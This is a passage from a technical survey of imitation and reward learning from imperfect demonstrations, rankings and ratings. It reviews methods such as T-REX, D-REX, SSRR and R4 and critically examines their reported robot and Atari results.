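BED recovered most of the lost performance. BCND, which Sojib and Begum did not tune, never got above 22% on the same data. They point out that someone struggling with the controls can return to the same situation several times and do the wrong thing each time. Wrong actions can then outnumber right ones in that situation even if most of the demonstrations are good.

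*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) filters segments of demonstrations, because discarding a whole demonstration for one mistake is wasteful. It uses BED to pick out good demonstrations and divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer. For each subtask, it fits a bell curve to a neural network's representations of the situations in the good demonstrations. It then discards the segments that lie furthest from the curve on average. The designer decides how many to discard.

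| Training data | Simulation, average of four tasks | Real robot, whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65% | 15% |
| Known bad demonstrations removed | 71% | 15% |
| Filtered by BED | 71% | 45% |
| Filtered by GiB | 73% | 70% |

In simulation, where five untrained people supplied the poor demonstrations, GiB's lead over BED was smaller than the variation between training runs. The real-robot result is more impressive but puzzling, because removing exactly the demonstrations known to be bad gave 15%, while BED, which tries to find the same ones, gave 45%. Either some of the "good" demonstrations were not very useful, or training on so little data gives erratic results. For safety, two of the researchers performed the bad demonstrations on the real robot, imitating common mistakes. Good demonstrations outnumbered bad ones in every set, so none of these tests covers the case where the majority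 assumption fails.

A robot can also use its own experience to judge which demonstrations it can follow. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni et al., 2026) considers human movements that are impossible for the robot. Its method gives more weight to movements like those the robot has already managed, and the robot adds to these as it practises. In one simulated test, only two of five demonstrated paths were within the learner's speed limits. The learner succeeded in all of its trials, compared with 50% without weights and 20% with weights from an earlier method designed to detect poor demonstrations. The method can therefore work even when most demonstrations are unusable.

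### Common mistakes and rare good strategies

Sorting good demonstrations from bad is hardest when most people make the same mistake, or when very few use the best strategy. For example, 800 of 1,000 drivers might roll through a stop sign, while 20 avoid the junction by taking a side street that is quicker and just as safe.

Trusted examples handle the common mistake well. If the trusted drivers always stop, the positive-unlabelled classifier scores rolling through as zero, however many people do it. But it also scores the side street as zero if no trusted driver took it. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of methods that look for behaviour resembling the expert's. It introduces ILID, which selects steps by the situations they lead to, so it could select the side street because it rejoins the trusted drivers' route.

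*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found in a racing simulator that more trusted data also helps. Its method trains a network to reconstruct the situations in trusted driving, and gives a low weight to any unlabelled situation that the network reconstructs badly. Half of the 48,000 unlabelled steps were good. With 100 trusted steps, the better of the method's two versions reached only 58% of the performance of GAIL trained on the unsorted data, probably because most of the good driving was unlike those 100 steps. With 600 trusted steps, about a quarter of one expert recording, both versions beat GAIL by at least 35%.

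Confidence labels depend on the annotators' judgment. If annotators recognise that the side street is a good idea, they can give it high confidence even though no trusted driver has demonstrated it. But if they roll through stop signs themselves, they may all approve of doing so, and adding more annotators won't help.

Estimating expertise fails in both cases. If every driver undervalues stopping by the same amount, a model with unbiased drivers and a true reward that places less value on stopping fits their demonstrations equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani's proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the true reward is one of the best-fitting ones. If only one driver knows the side street, that driver looks like someone with an unusual bias.

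BED has trouble detecting consistent mistakes. When an expert deliberately put the can in the wrong place, moving efficiently each time, BED missed 13 of 30 bad demonstrations, compared with 4 of 30 failures by the untrained users. The expert's bad demonstrations made up only a fifth of the data. If 80% of demonstrations shared a mistake, BED would presumably keep them and discard the rest.

This kind of filtering can keep less common strategies if they appear often enough in the data. Sojib and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations of lifting a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right and 20 with errors, and BED identified all the errors without rejecting demonstrations of either strategy. But each strategy was as common as the errors, so the test doesn't show what would happen to one that appears in 2% of the data. One example from their coffee-making task is less encouraging. GiB's measure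 of deviation peaked when the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright, a useful recovery that was rare in the data.

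## Can ranked demonstrations produce a policy better than any of them?

Ranked demonstrations can produce a policy better than the best of them, and in some early experiments the policy was several times better. A learner can use the ranking to infer what counts as an improvement, then continue improving beyond the best demonstration. However, many different reward functions can explain the same ranking, and some are badly wrong about behaviour that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

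### Why imitation stops near the demonstrator's level

Suppose a learner driver makes three drives that all reach the destination but strike the kerb five, three and one times. A policy cloned from all three will strike the kerb about three times per drive, or perhaps slightly fewer if the driver's mistakes were random and partly averaged out. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem because it also matches the average of the drives. Filtering or weighting the drives can bring the policy up to the level of the best one, which still strikes the kerb once.

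Now suppose an instructor ranks the drives from fewest strikes to most. A reward that penalizes each strike explains the ranking, and the best drive under that reward has no strikes, which nobody demonstrated. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* describes this as looking for a reward that explains the ranking, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for one that justifies the demonstrations.

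### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn a reward from rankings, researchers need a formula that connects the two. They nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also common in training language models on human preferences. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards of two demonstrations, the probability that a judge ranks $A$ above $B$ is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}.$$

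If the predicted returns are 2 and 1, the probability that the first is better is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the gap between the returns, so returns of 12 and 11 give the same answer. If each kerb strike lowers the return by 0.5, the drives with one and three strikes have returns of −0.5 and −1.5, and the probability is again 0.73.

Training minimises $-\ln P$ for the order that the judge gave. With a gap of 1, this loss is 0.31 if the judge agrees with the prediction and 1.31 if not. When the judge agrees, each update widens the gap in proportion to $1-P$, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 but only 0.05 at a gap of 3, so pairs that the model already orders confidently have little further influence. A reward of zero everywhere gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so training moves away from it.

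### T-REX

T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, 2019) applies this model to neural networks. It starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX cuts thousands of short clips from them and assumes that a clip from a better demonstration is better. This assumption is sometimes false, because a bad demonstration can include good stretches, but the clips provide enough examples to train a network. The network assigns a reward to each observation, adds up the rewards in each clip and learns to predict which clip ranks higher. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward. T-REX doesn't require a record of the demonstrator's actions, but training the policy requires a simulator.

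The T-REX experiments covered eight Atari games. The twelve demonstrations for each game came from partly trained game-playing programs and were ranked by their true scores. The reward network's input excluded the on-screen score.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
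| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

These are averages from the best of three training runs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, but two of those wins had little to do with learning the game's objective. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted scores poorly, and the policy happened to find a repeatable trick that makes an enemy jump off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, which was an improvement only because all the demonstrations had lost. When simulated robots had to run forward, T-REX beat the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality for two robots, but fell short of it at one level for a third.

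Rankings made by people are less accurate than true scores. When paid online workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, the majority judged 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. Using these rankings, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On a hopping robot, T-REX tolerated ranking errors in about 15% of pairs.

Collecting many comparisons is also laborious. Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles*, suggest that an expert could instead describe how much of the recorded behaviour was good or bad. The method still needs a few ordered pairs or known returns, because the same description fits many reward functions.

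### Making rankings by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrations and then runs the cloned policy with varying fractions of its actions replaced by random ones. It assumes that more noise worsens behaviour, so a run with 25% random actions ranks above one with 50%. T-REX then learns a reward from these ranked runs. Anything that becomes more common as noise increases is probably bad, and anything equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

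D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. In Breakout, it scored 95, while the best demonstration scored 59. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. On the hopping robot, D-REX nearly doubled the best demonstration's return, but GAIL, an ordinary imitation method, did better.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not their sizes. They prove that with three runs, the loss is lowest when the middle run's return is halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same returns as 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise should do little harm. In their tests on ten games and robots, performance fell along an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the curve's position and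 steepness depended on the task.

Their method, SSRR, estimates this curve. It first runs AIRL, an existing inverse reinforcement learning method, to get a rough reward and policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each run's total reward matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise during the first stage, which makes the rough reward more reliable on noisy runs.

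The table shows how closely learned returns correlated with true returns on three simulated robots, where 1 would be perfect.

| Method | Source of the noisy runs | Running | Hopping | Four-legged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-REX | Cloned policy | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| SSRR | Cloned policy | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| D-REX | Noisy-AIRL | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| SSRR | Noisy-AIRL | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

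On the hopping robot, most of the improvement came from better noisy runs, since D-REX did almost as well as SSRR when it used the same runs. The curve made a large difference only on the four-legged robot. Policies trained with SSRR earned between 2.6 and 3.3 times the return of the best demonstration. However, Chen and colleagues chose the best of five learned rewards for each method by comparing them with the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

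SSRR also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. The robot's successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrator's. The paper claims 40% more topspin, but that number is the increase in SSRR's learned reward. The ball's downward acceleration, which the paper uses to measure topspin, rose by only 14%.

Adding noise is a limited substitute for having a person rank the demonstrations. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that the effect of noise depends on whether it hits a critical moment, and that noisy runs don't cover every way of doing badly. The problem can be serious when the demonstration is a harmful success. Suppose the demonstrator always drives through red lights. Random actions will sometimes make the car brake at a red light,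 so stopping will be more common in the noisier runs, and D-REX is likely to learn that stopping is bad. An instructor could instead rank a careful drive above the illegal one. D-REX suits demonstrators who want the right thing but do it clumsily.

### Levels of expertise offline

T-REX, D-REX and SSRR all train their policies by trial and error. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) use rankings offline in *SPRINQL*. They assume the recordings come in levels, such as treatment decisions by specialists, experienced general practitioners and less experienced ones, with very few at the top level.

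SPRINQL first learns a reference reward $\bar r$ by applying the Bradley–Terry model to pairs from different levels, while keeping rewards within a level similar. Each level then gets a weight proportional to its average reference reward. If the averages are 3, 2 and 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The rest is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a weighted blend of all the levels, $d^U$, in place of the expert:

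$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r]-H(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[(r-\bar r)^2\big].$$

The last term keeps the learned reward close to the reference. Without it, the policy would imitate the blend, including the weaker doctors. Hoang and colleagues solve a simplified version of this problem and add a penalty to counter the usual overestimation of unrecorded actions.

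On six simulated robot tasks with three levels of data, SPRINQL averaged 67.7, where 100 is roughly the expert's level. Cloning with the same weights scored 15.4, DWBC 14.6 and DemoDICE 7.9. An offline adaptation of T-REX, which used the reference reward without matching the blend, also did worse than SPRINQL. These results show that rankings make weak data useful when expert data is scarce, but SPRINQL stayed below the expert on every task, so they don't show a policy surpassing its best demonstrations. SPRINQL also needs large amounts of weaker data with clearly identified levels.

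### Recent work

Researchers have since applied rankings to real robots and much larger datasets. In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) used T-REX to train a surgical robot to find and burn through the points where tissue is attached. T-REX outperformed imitation by 64% and 45% in two simulated tasks, and the robot succeeded in five of seven trials on real beef muscle.

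*Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model for robots on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Earlier general reward models learned to estimate progress from expert demonstrations, which left most failed and mediocre attempts unused. *Robometer* adds comparisons between trajectories, which are generated without further human labelling. These comparisons made the model better at distinguishing success from failure, even when all the training demonstrations came from experts.

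Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to avoid rankings. They treat each person's recordings as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal steps in unknown proportions, and train a classifier to predict who produced each step. Because the proportions differ between people, the classifier can separate the steps into two groups. It can't identify the optimal group, so an expert has to judge at least one step. The method did well even when only 5% to 15% of each person's steps were optimal, but it looks for optimal behaviour already in the data.

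### The right order for the wrong reason

The main objection to learning from rankings is that a learned reward can order the demonstrations correctly for the wrong reason. Reinforcement learning then finds behaviour that scores highly under this reward but is useless or harmful. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The demonstrations were made by adding noise to a good policy, so that their quality varied, and were ranked by the true reward. The training sets had 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons, and the test set had 1,770 comparisons of new trajectories.

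With the largest training set, the results were as follows.

| Task | Test comparisons ordered correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the bad policy earned more of the learned reward than the good policy did, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failure.

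In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which ranks positions in the same order as the real distance only while the spoon is in front. On either measure, a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth scores better than one 20 centimetres in front. But on the signed measure, a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth scores better still, so the robot moved the spoon past the person's face. T-REX also goes beyond its demonstrations by continuing a trend, which in the feeding task should have stopped at the mouth.

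In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any demonstration, so a tiny bonus for speed added up to a large total. Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds helped a great deal in reaching but not in feeding, where the misleading measurement was also the relevant one.

These failures occurred despite good test accuracy. When Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of human error in the rankings, policies became much worse while accuracy stayed high. Hiding the food from the reward network had a similar effect. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from the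 training data, but it learned to exploit the penalty and did even worse.

### Adding reasons to rankings

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for a reason as well as a preference. Suppose a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger one is always red in training. The preferences alone fit "red is better" and "larger is better" equally well, but the judge can show which is right by giving the reason "the cube is larger".

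Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network to turn each trajectory into a vector $\phi$. It then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along $\psi$ and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to the reward from $\phi_\parallel$, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. The stricter of two versions adds a penalty that makes the reward from $\phi_\perp$ equal for both trajectories, which prevents colour from influencing the comparison.

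Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours at test time. With camera images as input, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained only on picking up cubes ordered 17% of the swapped pairs correctly, far worse than guessing, so the model had evidently learned to rely on the colour red. After training on four tasks, in two of which the larger cube was blue, the ordinary model reached 53% on picking and the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 96%. A simpler way of using the same reasons reached 81%. ReCouPLe's advantage was smaller when the models received measurements such as positions instead of images, and on one of the four tasks it did slightly worse than the ordinary model. Providing reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons gave most of the benefit.

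All of these tests were run in simulation with automatically generated reasons, and real judges may give vague or mistaken ones. Reasons also seem unlikely to fix every failure that Tien and colleagues found. For example, if every spoon in the training data came from the front, "the spoon got closer to the mouth" is a correct reason, but it fits both the real distance and the signed distance.

### When extrapolation is justified

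Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which the learned policy must beat the average demonstration. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most one. Let $J^*$ be the best possible return and $J_D$ the demonstrations' average, both under the true reward. The policy is certain to do better than the demonstrations if

$$J^*-J_D>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

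Here $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the learned policy's feature totals and the optimal policy's. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrations must fall short of the best return by more than 2. The learned policy can therefore surpass a poor demonstrator more easily than a good one.

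In practice, nobody can check this condition, because it depends on the true reward. $\epsilon_r$ covers every situation, including those that appear in no demonstration, whereas test accuracy measures errors only on trajectories like those in the training data. A learned reward can therefore order 98% of test pairs correctly and still produce a policy that moves a spoon behind someone's head.

Brown and colleagues also prove that each random comparison halves the set of possible reward weights on average, so ten would eliminate 99.9% of it. Real comparisons are not random, so they can rule out less. Suppose an instructor ranks drives at 70, 60 and 50 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 40, and always prefers the slower one. The rule "slower is better" explains every comparison, but a policy that maximises it will stop the car. Thousands more comparisons between the same speeds would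 not rule it out, but the instructor could do so by preferring 40 to 10 in a single comparison.

Extrapolation is therefore most reasonable when the demonstrations vary separately in each respect that matters and the trend has a natural limit. Kerb strikes can't fall below zero, so continuing that trend is safe as long as the ranking also covers whatever the car might sacrifice to avoid the kerb. Where a trend could go too far, someone needs to compare the learned policy's behaviour with the demonstrations and retrain the reward. Tien and colleagues consider such repeated feedback promising, but it can't correct a reward network whose inputs don't show what the judge cares about, such as whether food is still on the spoon.

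## How do annotators' scores become a learned objective?

A ranking shows that drive B was better than drive A, and a score also shows by how much. If a drive's score is the sum of the values of its parts, a learner can estimate those values by ordinary regression, the same way one might estimate how much a garage adds to the price of a house. This works well when the scores are consistent, but people's scores are less so because people use scales differently, change their standards over time, and often judge a learner against what it did before.

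### Judging instead of demonstrating

Annotators who score recordings judge performances instead of demonstrating the task themselves. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) compares this role to judging an Olympic event or reviewing a restaurant. The annotator has to recognise a good performance but doesn't have to be able to give one. The recordings can come from the annotator, the learner or someone else.

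A designer can therefore score recordings long after they were made. In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) suggest using the logs of systems already in service. An instructor could score each drive in the taxi firm's month of dashcam files. Good and bad drives are both useful, and nobody has to drive badly on purpose, which El Asri and colleagues note is hard to do on demand.

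### Recovering the reward by regression

El Asri and colleagues and Burchfiel and colleagues study the same method, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. If the judge's score $v$ for a drive $\tau$ is the discounted total of its rewards, then

$$v=\sum_t\gamma^t\,w\cdot\phi(s_t)=w\cdot\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)=w\cdot f(\tau),$$

where $f(\tau)$ lists the drive's discounted feature totals. The weights are the same for every step, so they come out of the sum. The learner knows $f(\tau)$ from the recording and $v$ from the judge, so it can find the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible:

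$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_i\big(v_i-w\cdot f(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

For example, suppose the features count junctions cleared and drifts out of lane. One drive has totals (4, 1) and a score of 2, and another has totals (2, 3) and a score of −4. The only weights that fit both scores are (1, −2), since $4-2=2$ and $2-6=-4$. One drift therefore cancels out two cleared junctions in the judge's scoring, although the judge never stated this trade-off.

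If the judge had mistakenly scored the second drive at −3, the weights would have been (0.9, −1.6). A drift would then cancel out about 1.8 junctions instead of 2, and a policy would choose wrongly only when the trade-off was between 1.8 and 2 junctions per drift. More data helps correct the mistake. Adding a third drive that clears five junctions without drifting, correctly scored at 5, moves the weights to about (0.97, −1.67).

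Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, regression doesn't require a model of why the driver acted or a solution to a planning problem. It does require at least as many drives with linearly independent feature totals as there are features. For example, a drive with totals (8, 2) doesn't count as independent of one with totals (4, 1), because its totals are exactly double.

Regression also assumes that each score is the sum of the rewards over a demonstration, which may be its weakest assumption. An instructor would probably give ten out of ten to both a flawless five-minute drive and a flawless hour-long one. Without discounting, regression would then assign each minute of the longer drive one-twelfth as much reward.

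### How much a scoring error can cost

Burchfiel and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from bad scores. Let $\delta$ be the judge's largest error and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap between a given score and the regression's prediction of it. Under a condition explained below, the policy that is best for the learned reward loses at most

$$2(\delta+\varepsilon)$$

of true value compared with the best possible policy. The factor of two arises because the learned reward can undervalue the truly best policy by $\delta+\varepsilon$ and overvalue a worse one by the same amount. In the example with the misjudged drive, $\delta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0, because two weights can fit two scores exactly, so the loss is at most 2.

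The condition is that both policies' average feature totals are weighted averages of the scored drives' totals. A policy that clears six junctions and never drifts has totals (6, 0), which are not a weighted average of (4, 1) and (2, 3). They equal 1.8 times the first drive's totals minus 0.6 times the second's, so the possible error in the policy's value grows to $1.8+0.6=2.4$ times $\delta+\varepsilon$.

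The truly best policy lies within the range only if at least one scored drive did as well as that policy does on average, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a policy that surpasses all the demonstrations, although the chance of learning one was the attraction of learning from rankings. Regression can still find such a policy, as it would in the example, but the guarantee wouldn't limit its loss.

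In El Asri and colleagues' analysis, the squared error in the reward is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of scored recordings, provided the judge's errors are random and average to zero. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many scored recordings to keep the same error.

### Experiments with scored recordings

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite photograph divided into 1,350 squares. Each square had a true reward, from 10 for road to −10 for trees. The learner saw scored random walks across the map and had to learn which terrain to prefer. With 30 walks and scores rounded to five levels, the learned policy achieved over 0.8 of the best possible value. With nine walks and errors of up to 100% in each score, it achieved almost 0.8.

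These numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is. Burchfiel and colleagues shifted all the rewards so that the worst terrain counted as zero, so a policy that never left bare earth would score at least 0.5. They also used a computer program as the judge. It added up the true rewards and then applied random errors, which do less harm than a consistent bias such as a dislike of dirt tracks.

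In a harder version, the learner had about 63,000 image features and was not told which ones mattered. The regression included a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and after 30 accurately scored walks the policy achieved over 0.88. A learned reward also worked on a part of the map where the demonstrators had not travelled. Some of the demonstrators got stuck in trees, but the learner did not. Choosing the most informative walks for the judge to score might improve the results further, but there is probably no efficient way to do this in general, because Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with particular feature totals is strongly NP-hard.

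El Asri and colleagues investigated when scoring is worth the effort, using 50 randomly generated decision problems and a simulated judge who gave whole-number scores. With 300 recordings, two standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning matched the method that learned from scores only if the demonstrator acted optimally in at least 40% of situations for one and 60% for the other. With 500 recordings, these thresholds rose to 55% and 80%. Scores are therefore most useful when the demonstrators are poor or there are many recordings.

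El Asri and colleagues also used real users' ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, of 1,734 conversations with a spoken dialogue system that schedules appointments. They trained a model to predict these ratings, used it to score simulated conversations, and learned a reward from the scores. Compared with a handwritten policy, the policy learned from 1,500 conversations needed 4.8 turns instead of 6.5, and its predicted rating rose from 8.27 to 8.45. But a measure of how well the chosen appointment suited both sides fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The method had learned to favor shorter conversations because they pleased users, even though this made the system somewhat less useful. It is unclear whether users would have accepted that trade-off, because the predicted ratings came from the same model that had supplied the scores.

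### Rating-based reinforcement learning

People often find it easier to rate a clip "bad", "fair" or "good" than to estimate its total reward. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to produce rewards that explain such ratings. The network predicts each clip's total reward, and the method rescales these totals to between 0 and 1.

The method then divides this range into classes. If a person rates 50 of 100 clips as bad, 30 as fair and 20 as good, the boundary between bad and fair lies between the 50th and 51st lowest predicted totals. A strict judge and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries. With boundaries $B_0=0,\ldots,B_n=1$, the probability that a clip with predicted total $R$ belongs to class $i$ is

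$$Q_i=\frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}.$$

The exponent is positive only when $R$ lies between the two boundaries of the class, and a larger $k$ concentrates more of the probability on the most likely class. If the boundaries are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and $k$ is 30, a clip with a predicted total of 0.6 has an 8% probability of being bad, 88% of being fair and 4% of being good.

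Training minimises $-\ln Q_i$ for the class the person chose. If the person called this clip good, the loss is 3.1, and training raises the clip's predicted total. The loss takes the order of the classes into account, because that order is built into the boundaries. A "good" clip with a predicted total of 0.2, deep in the bad range, has a loss of 16.2. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that such a loss ignores the order and penalises mistaking a 4 for a 3 as much as mistaking it for a 1, but that isn't true of this formula. Their method, which adds a regression term, nevertheless did better than the original on six simulated tasks with synthetic ratings.

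White and colleagues tested the original method with 20 people who had no experience of the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, with each clip lasting one or two seconds. Seven people taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. People found rating less demanding and less frustrating, although they liked the two methods equally.

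However, these participants had only two classes, so the study doesn't show that finer ratings help. The evidence for finer ratings comes from one of the researchers, who rated the cheetah three times with each number of classes from two to eight. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that with eight classes it is hard to say what each one means.

Rating-based learning is also sensitive to its settings. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that moving the simulated rater's thresholds changed the results. With two rating classes, changing one function inside the reward network raised the cheetah's return from 130 to almost 300. A poor result may therefore reflect poor tuning.

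### Pushing away from low ratings

White and colleagues use a low rating only to learn the reward. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, also use it to push the policy directly away from what the clip shows. Every class below the top counts as a failure, but some failures count more than others. In tennis, for example, missing the ball completely is worse than hitting it just out. The policy maximises

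$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]+\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\omega_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_i\,\|\,D_\pi),$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned total reward, $D_i$ describes the clips in class $i$ and $D_\pi$ describes the policy's own behaviour. The weights $\omega_i$ are 1 for the lowest class, 0.5 for the next, then 0.25 and so on. (The paper prints a minus sign before the sum, which would pull the policy towards the bad clips and contradicts its stated aim.) To make the divergence easy to calculate, the method summarises each class, and the policy, by a single bell curve in many dimensions.

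The extra push improved the average return in 22 of 24 comparisons across six simulated tasks with three to six rating classes. Most gains were between 3% and 60%. The largest, 226% on a four-legged robot, is probably a typing error, because the same return and margin of error appear for a different robot in the same table. Both losses occurred with three classes, where the lowest class combines many kinds of failure.

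As in offline avoidance, pushing the policy away from a "good" clip also pushes it away from any correct behavior in that clip. The small weight limits this damage, but Wu and colleagues do not settle how to choose the weights. The divergence also has no upper limit, and Jang and colleagues rejected a similar objective for that reason.

### Using only the order of the ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, which drops the class boundaries. R4 repeatedly picks one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted total reward. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the clips' ratings. For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{3}(1+0+1)\approx0.67$.

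Ordinary ranks work poorly for training because they stay the same until two clips swap places. R4 uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the predicted totals.

Kharyal and colleagues argue that White and colleagues' loss can exclude the judge's true reward because it pulls clips in the same class towards the same total, even if some are better than others. They prove that R4's loss doesn't do this. If the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the true reward, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that put every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. That very large set still includes rewards that order the clips correctly for the wrong reason, such as the one that sent a spoon past a person's head. R4 also discards the distances between scores, so it is closer to learning from ranked levels than to regression.

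Kharyal and colleagues used a simulated rater to compare R4 with the earlier rating method and three preference methods, giving each the same number of judgements. The table shows average final returns over five runs.

| Task | R4 | Earlier rating method | Best preference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Two-legged standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
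| Four-legged walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Four-legged running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 had the highest return on five of the six tasks, though its lead over the runner-up in two-legged walking was smaller than the spread of either method's results. Kharyal and colleagues also claim that R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods on three tasks, but their reported test results meet their own significance threshold only for humanoid standing.

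The comparison probably exaggerates R4's advantage. Rose and colleagues obtained returns above 830 with the earlier rating method on what seems to be the same walking task, using a different learning algorithm. The simulated rater was also unusually precise, since at the start of training it sorted walking clips into 16 classes without error, whereas a preference only recorded which of two clips was better.

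The test with human raters is more convincing. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both, and chose how many rating classes to use. With 100 ratings per person, R4 achieved an average return of 1,410 on the hopper, compared with 724 for the earlier method. It also did better on the arm. Both methods learned from ratings and nobody gave preferences, so the study doesn't show whether ratings are better feedback than preferences.

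### Ratings compared with preferences

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, while a rating on a five-point scale can provide up to $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits, but only if the judge uses all five ratings equally often. Early in training, nearly every clip is bad. If 90% of clips get the lowest rating and the rest are spread evenly over the other four, a rating provides only about 0.67 bits on average. White et al. and Kharyal et al. both report this kind of imbalance.

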